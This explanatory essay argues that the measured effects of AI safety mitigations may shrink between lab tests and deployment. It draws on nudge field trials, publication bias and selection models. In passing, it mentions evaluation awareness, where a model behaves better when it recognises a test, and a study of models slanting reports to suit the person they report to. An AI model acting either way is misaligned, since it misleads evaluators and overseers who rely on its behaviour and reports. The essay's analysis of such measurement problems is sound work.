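# Why the measured effects of AI safety mitigations may shrink between the lab and deployment

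## What the effect of a safety mitigation is and how it can shrink

A safety mitigation is a change to an AI model, or to the system around it, meant to make harmful behaviour rarer. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, place filters in front of them to block suspicious messages, and run monitors that flag harmful output. They usually publish a number showing the mitigation's effect, such as a fall in the success rate of attacks from 40% to 4%. Such results also matter to regulators, who have begun to treat pre-release safety tests as their main empirical basis for oversight, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026).

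People use test results to forecast how well something will work in ordinary use, and in other fields such forecasts have often been too high. In *Will It Scale*, Al-Ubaydli and List (2024) call this a "voltage drop", because a tested programme loses strength as it moves away from its ideal setting, much as voltage falls along a cable. Nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented, had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points in studies published in academic journals but only 1.4 points in the complete records of two government units. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour afterwards. It cites a medical study in which models that scored well on tests still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

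### What goes into the number

The effect of a safety mitigation is the difference between how often something bad happens without it (the base rate) and how often it happens with it. To interpret a measured effect, you need to know what the mitigation was, what the researchers compared it with, what they counted, and which inputs they used.

The choice of comparison alone can change a mitigation's measured effect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters for a chatbot on one sample of prompts from people hired to break it. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with an input filter, and 0.5% with filters on both input and output. The input filter lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points compared with the safety-trained model and by 14 compared with the model without safety training,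 while safety training by itself lowered it by 2.

Outsiders often get only one of the two rates. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most AI companies published test results from either before or after they applied their mitigations, but not both. A low rate with the mitigation in place is hard to interpret alone, because the model may have been too weak to do the harmful thing even without it.

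A measured effect also depends on the outcome researchers choose. They may count harmful answers, or attacks that a monitor missed, but the most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies calculate this rate in different ways. Some give the attacker one try per harmful request, while others count a success if any of several hundred tries works. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try succeeds 98% of the time given 392 tries. The paper likens comparing the two rates to comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another.

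Measured effects also depend on a judge, usually another language model, that decides which answers are harmful and sometimes makes mistakes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both misbehave half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates of misbehavior are still 46% and 60%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. A mitigation that changes the style of a model's refusals could produce a spurious effect in the same way.

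*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recorded attack results together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. For defences, it also recorded how much the defence reduced usefulness. This is sensible because a filter that blocks every message would stop all the harmful ones but make the model useless.

A test result by itself supports claims only about inputs like those tested. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, one can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful answers on prompts of that sort is below 0.57%. The result gives no upper bound on the rate in deployment without a further assumption linking the test prompts to live traffic.

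### What deployment adds

Real use differs from testing partly because users have long conversations, while 68% of the 210 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) consist of isolated single exchanges. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described how worrying signals can emerge gradually, within a conversation or across several.

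Deployed models also run inside other software that gives them tools or divides up their work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside each of three such arrangements. Two of the arrangements lowered measured safety by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, which splits a task among separate model calls, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in 14 cases. You therefore can't tell from testing the model alone how much the surrounding software will affect its safety.

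Some users are attackers who have a reason to keep trying and can change their approach once they learn what the defence blocks. The traffic also changes over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked misbehaviour across about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that rates often changed more while one model was in use than when a new model replaced it, although updates to the models' standing instructions make that comparison harder to interpret. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five benchmark builders and found that they knew about these differences but had little clarity about what to do.

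### Absolute and relative effects

Suppose a filter cuts harmful answers from 40% to 4% on a set of hard test prompts. Its absolute effect is 36 percentage points, and its relative effect is a 90% reduction. In ordinary traffic, 10 in 10,000 answers might be harmful without the filter. If the filter still stops 90% of them, it removes 9 in 10,000. The absolute effect has shrunk from 36 percentage points to 0.09, even though the relative effect is unchanged.

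Medical researchers have long known that the same relative reduction in risk prevents fewer events when the base rate is lower. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood-pressure treatment that cuts strokes by 40% in two groups of patients. In the moderate-risk group, 200 in 1,000 patients would have a stroke within five years without treatment, and the treatment prevents 80 of those strokes. In the mild-risk group, where the base rate is 15 in 1,000, it prevents 6.

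Colnet and colleagues argue that the absolute difference is generally easier to transfer to a new setting than the ratio, because it requires adjusting for fewer differences between populations. But for yes-or-no outcomes their result holds only at some base rates, and they regard the ratio as the natural measure when a treatment can only prevent bad events. A filter is such a treatment, since it can only remove harmful answers that would otherwise have appeared. Its catch rate might therefore carry over to deployment. A 36-point cut cannot carry over if the base rate there is 0.1%, because the rate can fall by at most 0.1 points.

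*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* uses the same reasoning to correct benchmark results, multiplying the failure rate on test prompts by how common such requests are in real traffic. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, refused 98% of test prompts about self-harm and 95% of hateful ones. Weighted by how often each topic comes up in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, these similar refusal rates imply about 1 harmful answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hate. The correction adjusts only for the base rate and assumes that the model fails on real requests as often as on the test prompts.

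Estimates of relative effects become very uncertain when the base rate is close to zero. *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a study of models that slant their reports to suit the person they report to, estimated that one mitigation cut the bias by 33%, with a 90% interval from a 20% increase to a 66% reduction. The paper therefore treats the absolute differences as the more stable summary.

Judging errors also distort the measured effect more when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On the hard prompts, the invented filter's measured relative effect would be 88%, close to the true figure. In ordinary traffic, about 100 false alarms per 10,000 answers would far outnumber the 10 real cases, and the measured relative effect would be 8%. Someone comparing the two figures would wrongly conclude that the filter had failed in deployment.

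### Inflation and poor transfer

A mitigation's effect can be smaller in deployment than the published number for two reasons. One is inflation, where the published number was too high even for the test that produced it. The other is poor transfer, where the number was right for the test but deployment differs from the test in a way that reduces the effect.

Inflation comes from chance combined with selection. Suppose a team tests ten equally good filters, each on its own 100 prompts. Every filter has a true rate of letting harmful answers through of 10%, but the lowest measured rate among the ten will on average be between 5% and 6%, and the team will write up that result. Each measurement is unbiased on its own, but selecting the lowest makes the reported rate too low on average. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, compare this to the winner's curse in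 auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

The same thing happens across a whole field through publication bias, the distortion caused by some results being more likely than others to be published. Small studies make it worse because they tend to have low statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with low power gets a clear result mostly when luck has exaggerated the effect. Kaur estimates that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, have a power of 23% and 19%, respectively, to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. One remedy for selection is preregistration, in which researchers make a dated, fixed record of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they see the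 results. This leaves them less room to pick the luckiest filter afterwards and present it as the only one they tried.

An effect can transfer poorly to a new setting even without luck or selection. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe how early trials found that fortified salt reduced anaemia, but a later study in a broader population found no effect. One proposed reason is that the early trials sought out adolescent women. The AI counterpart is context shift, which means any difference between test and deployment in the inputs, users, surrounding system or outcome.

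A mitigation's effect can shrink just because the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the invented filter catches 95% of harmful answers to blunt requests and 45% of those that emerge from long conversations. If 90% of the harmful answers in the test come from blunt requests, the filter cuts harmful answers by 90% overall. If only half do in live traffic, the cut is 70%, even though the filter's catch rate for each kind is the same. The catch rates themselves can also fall if attackers adapt, or if the model behaves better when it recognises that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

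Repeating the test with fresh prompts from the same source separates the two explanations. The lucky filter's score will drift back towards its true 10%, because the second result isn't selected for being high. A filter with poor transfer will keep scoring as well as before. However, a judge with a consistent bias will repeat its errors, so a repeat exposes that kind of inflation only if the researchers change the judge or check its ratings against people's.

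### Tests built from hard cases

Much of the drop in absolute effects is by design. Williams and colleagues distinguish two uses of safety tests, which are to stress a model in situations that will almost never arise and to characterise its misbehaviour, including how often it will occur. Hard prompts suit the first use. OpenAI's safety report for *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a 2026 model, describes a test set built around cases that existing models were still getting wrong, and states that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. Estimating how often misbehaviour will occur requires something closer to a sample of real use, such as deployment simulation, which replays the openings of past conversations to an unreleased model.

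Hard prompts also reduce the number of samples needed to detect an effect. Detecting the invented filter's cut from 40% to 4% with 80% power takes roughly two dozen prompts with the filter and as many without. Detecting the same relative cut in ordinary traffic, from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, takes around 11,000 answers with the filter and as many without, plus a judge that almost never raises a false alarm.

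OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures from both the lab and deployment on how an update changed the share of answers that fell short of the company's guidelines.

| Subject of the conversation | Undesired answers on hard tests | Relative cut on the tests | Relative cut in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
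| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Two of the relative effects shrank by a moderate amount. The effect for self-harm stayed about the same or grew slightly, but OpenAI had introduced other safeguards alongside the new model, so the update may not account for all of it. The absolute effects are tiny in every row. OpenAI estimates that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so even a perfect fix for that problem would change the answers to only about that fraction of messages.

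Effects can also grow between the lab and deployment. A test made of cases that defeat existing defences leaves out the easy ones, and a filter may catch nearly all of those in ordinary traffic. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues make a similar point about public programmes, some of which gain from scale as costs fall or as participants benefit from one another. But hard cases can also inflate the measured effect. If developers collect prompts on which the old model failed, a new model with different weaknesses will look better on them even if it is no safer overall.

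## How nudge effects fell when every government trial was counted

The nudge effects given earlier, 8.7 percentage points in academic journals and 1.4 points in government records, come from *RCTs to Scale* by DellaVigna and Linos (2020). Such comparisons are rare because they require a list of every study someone ran, including those nobody wrote up. DellaVigna and Linos got these lists from two government units and spent most of the paper working out why the two averages differ so much.

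### Two sets of field trials

A city might nudge its residents by rewriting a confusing letter about unpaid fines, or by sending a postcard that asks people to fix up their homes to meet the building code. Governments have set up more than 200 teams, often called nudge units, to design and test such changes. DellaVigna and Linos worked with two in the United States: the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which serves federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which at the time worked mainly with cities. Between 2015 and July 2019, the two units ran 165 trials on more than 37 million people.

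DellaVigna and Linos kept the trials that assigned people at random, had a clear control group, offered no money and measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got a vaccine. They excluded nudges that change the default (what happens to people who do nothing) because the nudge units hardly ever tested one. That left 126 trials of 243 nudges (the published version counts 241). For the journal sample, they took 102 studies from two earlier reviews, to avoid picking papers by hand, and applied the same rules. They also removed laboratory experiments and surveys about hypothetical choices, which left 26 papers with 74 nudges.

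| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges | 74 | 243 |
| People | 505,337 | about 23.5 million |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median minimum detectable effect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Average effect relative to that take-up | 33.5% | 8.1% |

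Both sets consist of randomised trials in which people made real choices, so even the journal figure comes from the field. But the two sets differed greatly in sensitivity. A trial's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect it would detect 80% of the time, and for the typical journal nudge this was more than four times the average effect in the government trials.

The government average is free of publication bias because the units logged the plan and result of every trial in an internal registry and then helped to retrieve all the records. About 87% of the trials had never appeared in a working paper or journal. Publication bias can arise because journals reject dull results or because researchers never write them up, but neither can affect an average that includes unpublished trials from a complete registry. DellaVigna and Linos excluded some trials because of their design,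 not their results.

In their *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos also report that 13 of the 241 nudges in the full government records had a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction, compared with none of the 74 nudges published in journals.

### Signs that journals selected lucky results

A result is usually considered statistically significant if the measured effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which is a measure of how much the result would vary by chance. In a trial with a minimum detectable effect of 6.3 points, the measured effect must be about 4.4 points or more to be significant. If the nudge truly adds 1.4 points, the result is significant only if chance makes the measured effect about three times the true one. In the typical government trial, a measured effect of about 0.6 points is enough.

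If journals mostly publish significant results, less sensitive published trials should report larger effects. This held among the journal nudges, where each extra percentage point of minimum detectable effect went with about one extra point of measured effect. In the government trials, the increase was only 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When DellaVigna and Linos extrapolated both trends to a hypothetical trial large enough to detect any effect, the estimated effect was around 1 point in both sets.

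That extrapolation probably overstates the effect of selection. In-person nudges tend to have small samples and may work better than letters. Researchers may also choose a small sample because they expect a large effect. Either of these would make smaller trials in journals show larger effects, even if journals published every trial.

The number of results just above the significance threshold is harder to explain without selective publication. Many trials test several nudges against one control group, and one that works may be enough for publication, so DellaVigna and Linos looked at the best result in each paper. In 9 journal papers it was between 1.96 and 2.96 standard errors, just above the threshold, and in only 2 was it between 0.96 and 1.96. The government trials had no such jump at the threshold. Of the three journal papers whose best result fell short of significance, two emphasized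 a subgroup or a different outcome that did reach it. These counts are small, though. If each of the 11 results near the threshold had been equally likely to fall on either side, at least 9 would have fallen above it about 3% of the time.

DellaVigna and Linos also fitted a statistical model of this selection and estimated that a trial with no significant result was about a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with at least one. Correcting for that lowered the average effect in the journal trials from 8.7 percentage points to 3.2 (standard error 1.9).

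Researchers had written up 16 of the 126 government trials as academic papers, and here too significant results were over-represented. Yet the nudges in those 16 trials averaged only 0.97 points, less than the 1.4 for the full set. Selection did little to inflate the average because chance has little effect on the results of large trials. These trials also allow a rare test of the correction, because the average for the full set is known. Applied to the 16 papers, the model estimates an average of 0.36 points for the full set, which is further from the true 1.4 than the uncorrected 0.97. Sixteen trials are few, however, and academics may have chosen them for reasons besides significance.

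### Why the published share is 70%

The 2020 working paper stated that publication bias, made worse by low statistical power, could account for the full difference in nudge effects between journals and government units. The figure to use is about 70%, from the version published in *Econometrica* in 2022. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest.

The change seems to come from the method. The claim about the full difference relied on the extrapolated lines, an approach that counts anything correlated with low statistical power as selection. Even in 2020, the selection model accounted for only about three-quarters of the gap, reducing it from 7.3 points to 1.8. The 2022 estimate comes from a model that accounts for selection and the type of nudge together. In one variant in the supplement, the journal average is 6.7 points before any correction and 2.8 after correcting for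 selection. If the journal nudges had also resembled the government ones in topic and delivery, the model predicts that their average would have been about 1.5 points, almost the same as its estimate for the government trials.

The journal and government nudges differed a lot. Researchers delivered 28% of the journal nudges in person, while government units delivered less than 1% of theirs that way and mostly used email, letters or postcards. More than half of the government nudges simplified a message or added information, compared with only 5% of the journal nudges. Government units also tended to measure outcomes later. Adjusting for the type of nudge and the outcome, but not for statistical power, cut the gap in average effect from 7.3 percentage points to 2.3.

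So selection on its own seems to explain about three-quarters of the gap, and the nudges' features on their own about two-thirds. The shares overlap because some features, such as delivery in person, tend to occur with small samples, where selection distorts results most. With 26 papers, it is hard to separate the two contributions, so the 70% figure is rough.

Academic skill does not appear to matter. Nudges designed by the Behavioural Insights Team's staff averaged 1.7 points. Those from the Office of Evaluation Sciences averaged 1.0, as did the subset of them that involved a university academic. Government staff did face tighter constraints. When rating how close a trial came to the one they had wanted to run, on a five-point scale, they typically answered 3, while most academics answered 4 or 5. But these ratings and the other features of how teams ran their trials explained little of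 the gap.

### Sixfold in points, twofold in log odds

The size of the drop also depends on the scale used to measure it. Government nudges usually started from a lower take-up, and when few people would act anyway, even doubling their number adds few percentage points. DellaVigna and Linos therefore repeated the comparison in log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the effect in log odds is how much the nudge raises their natural logarithm. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 51% are both 1 percentage point, but the first is 0.70 in log odds and the second is 0.04.

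On this scale the journal nudges averaged 0.50 and the government nudges 0.27, so the gap is about twofold instead of sixfold. The average gives a lot of weight to government trials with very low base rates, where a small gain in percentage points is a large gain in odds. The median was 0.32 in the journals and 0.10 in government, a threefold gap. The calculation excludes a dozen government nudges, mostly because take-up in the control group was zero or unknown.

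A city treasurer who wants to know how many more people will pay their bills needs the effect in percentage points. Someone who wants to apply the result somewhere with a very different base rate may do better with log odds, for the reasons given earlier. The claim that nudges lost five-sixths of their effect is true only when the effect is measured in percentage points.

### Motivated people and narrow outcomes

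Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, offer a partly rival explanation. They argue that a reminder or a clearer letter helps people who already mean to act but forget or put it off, and does little for people who don't want to act. If so, an effect measured on motivated people will shrink in a more reluctant population. They add that many trials count the behaviour in only one place or for only a few days, so they miss people who would have done the same thing elsewhere or slightly later.

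They tested both ideas on 123 trials, 65 by academics and 58 by a government agency, including many of those that DellaVigna and Linos had used. They used the share of the control group that acted without a nudge as a proxy for motivation. Effects grew with that share up to about 30% and then declined, presumably because few people remained to persuade. The share was about 14 percentage points higher in the academic trials than in the government trials. The academic trials were also 29 points more likely to count only some of the ways people could act, and 29 points more likely to stop counting within a week. Academic nudges had effects 5.7 points larger on average, and adjusting for these differences reduced the gap to 3.0 points.

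Part of the motivation result may be arithmetic. A nudge that adds 0.3 to the log odds of take-up raises it by about 0.3 percentage points where it starts at 1%, and by about 7 points where it starts at 50%, even if people are equally responsive in both places. In a later version of the paper, Saccardo and colleagues call the quantity "baseline propensity", which is closer to what control take-up measures. They have other evidence that motivation matters, though. In the vaccination trials described below, reminders worked better on patients who had recently had a flu shot. A trial of similar messages in Rhode Island, which targeted people still unvaccinated a month or two after every adult became eligible, found no effect. Only 2% of its control group got vaccinated during the study, compared with 31% in the California trial.

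The evidence on outcomes is stronger because it comes from a single randomised trial. In early 2021, UCLA Health, a health system in California, sent text messages reminding patients to book a first COVID-19 vaccination there. The trial covered 187,134 patients, and Saccardo and colleagues used the state's immunisation registry to see who had been vaccinated anywhere in California.

| Vaccinations counted | Vaccinated without a reminder | Effect of the reminder |
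|---|---|---|
| At UCLA Health, within four weeks | 10.6% | 2.8 points |
| At UCLA Health, within eight weeks | 13.4% | 2.8 points |
| Anywhere in California, within four weeks | 30.2% | 1.0 points |
| Anywhere in California, within eight weeks | 38.8% | 0.5 points |

Within four weeks, the reminder added 28 vaccinations per 1,000 patients at UCLA Health, but only 10 per 1,000 when vaccinations anywhere in the state were counted. The other 18 would have happened anyway, at a pharmacy or another clinic. By eight weeks the statewide gain had fallen to 5 per 1,000, small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.08). The paper's introduction gives the eight-week effect as 0.05 percentage points, but that looks like a slip, since the results section gives 0.5 and describes the effect as halved.

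This effect is called substitution, because the nudge changes where or when people act more than whether they act. Such a nudge can still be useful, since earlier vaccination is valuable during a pandemic and a clinic may have good reasons to want patients to come to it. But a health department that read "2.8 points" as the number of extra people vaccinated would have overestimated the effect by a factor of nearly three at four weeks and more than five at eight. An AI developer could make the same mistake if a new filter sends some determined users to a competitor and the developer counts harmful answers only on its own chatbot.

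The trial accurately measured the 2.8-point effect, but on a narrower outcome than the one most people care about. The estimate was not inflated in the sense used earlier, because the trial was so large that repeating it in the same conditions would probably give a similar number. If Saccardo and colleagues are right, some of the gap that DellaVigna and Linos attribute to selection is really due to poor transfer.

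Their account supplements the publication bias explanation. They found signs of selective publication in the academic trials too, and 3.0 of the 5.7 points remain after their adjustment. Substitution doesn't always occur. In a later trial of reminders for booster shots, UCLA Health had no appointments to offer and directed patients to CVS, a pharmacy chain that already gave most of the boosters. The researchers found no substitution there, perhaps because there were few other places to draw people from.

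### Whether an average effect means anything

In a separate and much broader meta-analysis, Mertens and colleagues pooled published nudge studies and reported an average effect of d = 0.43, where d is the difference between the nudged and control groups in standard deviations. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, called that figure implausibly large. They pointed out that Mertens and colleagues had themselves estimated 0.31 if publication bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, but had based their conclusions on the uncorrected number. Szaszi and colleagues tried three other corrections on the same data and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

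In another letter, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier and colleagues gave a lower estimate of 0.04. Despite the title, an average near zero is compatible with many nudges that work well and many that backfire. Even in the scenario with severe bias, where the average is 0.08, 95% of individual nudges would have effects between −0.92 and 1.08, though Szaszi and colleagues suspect that publication bias itself creates much of this spread. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging* (2026) criticises Maier and colleagues for presenting the average as the key finding without reporting how much effects varied around it.

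Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who write the blog Data Colada, reject the averages themselves. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they argue that the 0.43 average includes studies that don't validly test a nudge and combines results that have no common scale. Gelman (2023), in *Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson, and Uri Simonsohn agree with us*, welcomed their argument but corrected their statement that the letters about Mertens and colleagues proposed a much smaller overall average, perhaps as low as zero. His letter with Szaszi proposed no average. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) applies the same argument to the 8.7-point average from academic journals. The default changes that DellaVigna and Linos excluded are an extreme example. The three in the journal papers had effects of −0.1, 3.9 and 91 points, and it is hard to think of a decision for which their average would be useful.

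This objection seriously weakens the 8.7-point figure. It weakens the 1.4-point figure less, because nearly all the government nudges changed a message from an agency to the public, and the outcomes were things the agencies wanted to change. But few individual trials had effects close to 1.4 points. The model that best fits the government data in the 2020 paper splits the trials into two groups, with about 78% in a group centred on 0.3 points and the rest in a group centred on 5.1. Someone forecasting the next trial should therefore expect a very small effect most of the time and a respectable one occasionally.

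### What experts expected

DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people, mostly academics, students and practitioners, to predict both averages from a description of the samples. The median prediction for the journal nudges was 6 points, not far below the actual 8.7. For the government nudges it was 4 points, nearly three times the actual average. The respondents correctly expected smaller effects in government, but they underestimated the difference.

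People with more experience of field trials predicted the effects of the government nudges more accurately. Researchers who had never run a trial predicted 5 points, those who had run at least five predicted 3.5, and the 28 respondents who worked in nudge units predicted 1.95. But the nudge unit staff were not good at judging nudges in general, since they put the average effect in journals at 3.3 points, which was much too low. Each group seems to have based its predictions on the results it saw most often, and the nudge unit staff had seen the results of ordinary government trials, including the unremarkable ones.

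Predicting the effects of individual nudges was harder. Each respondent also guessed the effects of three real government nudges, drawn from a set of 14. The median guesses tended to be somewhat higher for nudges with larger true effects, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Experienced researchers did no better than the other respondents.

### Trials that did not repeat each other

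The government units tested their own nudges, on different people and usually by different means, rather than rerunning the ones published in journals. This limits what the comparison can establish, as DellaVigna and Linos acknowledge. Journals may favour results that were significant by luck, but they may also favour unusually effective nudges. If the journal trials were repeated, the average effect would fall if luck had raised it but hold up if better nudges had, in which case governments would do well to copy them. The link between low statistical power and large effects suggests that luck played a big part, but we can't tell from the data how big.

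The 1.4-point average may also understate what nudges can achieve. It excludes defaults, which tend to have larger effects. It also includes every version of a message that a trial tested, while an agency can adopt the one that worked best. Picking the best version exaggerates its effect, but much less with samples of 10,000 than with the smaller samples of a typical journal trial.

The ratio of 8.7 to 1.4 depends on how small the journal trials were, how strongly journals preferred significant results, and how far the agencies' letters and emails differed from what academics had tried. These can all be different in other fields, including for a filter or monitor in AI safety, so the same discount shouldn't be applied there. The comparison does show that a published average can be several times too high as a forecast of what happens elsewhere, and that most experts will underestimate the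 difference.

Separating the causes would require rerunning the nudges from the 26 papers. Suppose one nudge had added 20 points when delivered in person in a trial of 400 people. If it added only 5 when researchers repeated it the same way with 10,000 similar people, the original figure was inflated. If it still added 20 in person but only 5 when an agency turned it into a letter, the original figure was right, but the effect shrank when the delivery changed.

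## Allowing for studies and results that were never published

Few fields have a complete registry to compare their journals with or have systematically rerun their published studies. In the rest, researchers have to estimate from the published results alone how much selection has inflated them. They can do this because selection leaves the pattern seen in the nudge trials published in journals, where the least sensitive trials reported the largest effects.

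### How much selection inflates an average

Suppose many teams test the same nudge, and journals publish only the trials with a significant positive result. Let t be the nudge's true effect and s the standard error of each trial. A trial's measured effect is t + s × Z, where Z is the trial's luck, a random number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The result is significant if the measured effect exceeds 1.96 × s, which happens when Z exceeds c = 1.96 − t/s. The average effect in the published trials is therefore

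t + s × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

Here Φ(c) is the probability that Z falls below c, so 1 − Φ(c) is the share of trials that reach significance. φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c, and the whole fraction is the average luck of the published trials.

A trial with a standard error of 2.25 points has a minimum detectable effect of 6.3 points (2.8 standard errors), like the typical journal nudge trial. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the average in the government units, c is 1.34. Only 9% of trials reach significance, and those trials have an average luck of 1.80, so the published average is 1.4 + 2.25 × 1.80, or about 5.5 points. With the same true effect and a standard error of 0.28, as in the typical government trial, c is −3.04, nearly every trial is significant, and the published average stays at 1.4.

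| Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Trials reaching significance | Published average (true effect 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.8 | 99.9% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 29% | 2.6 |
| 2.25 | 6.3 | 9% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 5% | 9.5 |

Journals publish some null results, which reduces the inflation. If trials without a significant positive result were a tenth as likely to be published as those with one, the published average at a standard error of 2.25 would be 3.2 points. If journals published only significant positive results, it would be 5.5 points, still well below the 8.7 that journal nudges averaged. This fits the earlier evidence that some of the journal nudges worked better.

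### Detecting selection and correcting for it

The simplest check for selective publication is to plot each study's effect against its standard error. Assuming true effects don't depend on sample size, the average effect should be the same at every level of precision if journals publish everything. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows that, under this assumption, a slope is valid evidence of selection, although some forms of selection produce no slope.

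Many analysts also extend the line to a standard error of zero and treat the effect there as the corrected average. Andrews and Kasy warn against this because selective publication makes the relationship between effect and standard error nonlinear. A straight line through the table's published averages at standard errors of 1 and 4 reaches about 0.3 points at zero, although the true effect is 1.4.

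The plot is also misleading if small studies test stronger treatments, as may be the case with in-person nudges. In AI tests, the standard error of a success rate also depends on the rate itself. If one filter cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 1% and another cuts it from 20% to 15% on the same number of prompts, the first result will have a smaller standard error, so effect size and precision are linked even if every result is published. When most papers use the same few benchmarks, their sample sizes may also vary too little for the plot to be informative.

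Another check compares the number of results just above and just below the significance threshold. It assumes that the counts would change smoothly without selection, so a jump at 1.96 standard errors suggests selection against results that fall short. Among nudges published in journals, DellaVigna and Linos found the 9-to-2 split described earlier when they counted only the best result in each paper, but no such jump when they counted every nudge. The test therefore depends on knowing which result determined whether a paper was published. It also misses selection that increases gradually with significance, and it doesn't provide a corrected estimate of the effect.

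Andrews and Kasy's method is a selection model, which estimates how likely studies with different results are to be published. The version for ordinary collections of studies assumes that a study's chance of publication depends only on its z-statistic (the measured effect divided by its standard error) and that true effects are unrelated to standard errors. The analyst then finds the publication probabilities and the spread of true effects that best explain the published results. Those results depend only on the ratios between the probabilities, so the model can correct an average but can't be used to estimate how many studies are missing.

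Estimating this selection takes weaker assumptions where researchers have systematically repeated published studies. If the repeats are as large as the originals and there is no selection, the original should be the significant one in about half the pairs where only one result is significant. If journals are ten times as likely to publish significant results as others, it will be the original in ten such pairs for every one in which it is the repeat. From repeats in experimental economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as others. In studies of minimum wages and employment, they estimated a ratio of about 3 for significant negative effects. For deworming and children's weight, they couldn't rule out that there was no selection. These differences between fields are another reason not to apply the discount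 for nudges elsewhere.

The share of studies that fail to replicate is, by itself, a poor measure of selective publication. In the example above, a repeat of a significant trial with a standard error of 2.25 has only a 9% chance of also being significant, even if journals publish everything.

The selection model can also give wrong estimates if the analyst assumes the wrong distribution of true effects. Most nudges in the journals had modest effects, but a few had very large ones. DellaVigna and Linos found that a single bell curve fitted these effects badly and biased the correction, so they combined two. Even then, as described earlier, the model moved the estimate for the 16 published government trials away from the known average.

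### When p-hacking makes the bias smaller

Researchers can also change their results before submitting them, by repeating or adjusting an analysis until the result is significant. This is called p-hacking, after the p-value used to judge significance. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) show mathematically that the effect of p-hacking on the published average depends on how researchers do it.

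"Fast" p-hacking means rerunning the whole experiment and discarding attempts that aren't statistically significant. In one model, it never reduces the bias, and increases it whenever researchers find the extra attempts worthwhile. "Slow" p-hacking means making small changes, such as dropping a few outliers, until a nearly significant result becomes significant. In the same model, this increases the bias when journals publish most null results, but reduces it when they publish very few.

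In the example with a standard error of 2.25, a trial needs a measured effect of 4.4 points to be significant, and the published average is 5.5. If researchers adjust every result between 3.4 and 4.4 up to exactly 4.4, journals publish about twice as many trials. The added trials all report the smallest effect that gets published, so the published average falls to 4.9. If journals had published everything, the same adjustments would have raised the average from 1.4 to 1.45.

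Cai and colleagues applied a version of the model to 328 of the published nudge studies that Mertens and colleagues had pooled, taking the most significant estimate from each. The average was d = 0.53, but they estimated a true average of 0.17 (standard error 0.13). They also estimated that selection without p-hacking would have produced a published average of 0.96. On these figures, p-hacking offset 54% of the bias that selection alone would have caused. But in studies of whether development aid raises economic growth, they estimated that p-hacking increased the bias by 27%.

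The nudge studies do have a visible cluster of results just above 1.96, as slow p-hacking would produce. But the 0.96 describes a hypothetical literature, and it assumes that true effects follow a single bell curve. That assumption failed for DellaVigna and Linos in a different set of nudges. Cai and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. Even if they are right, the published average was about three times the true one.

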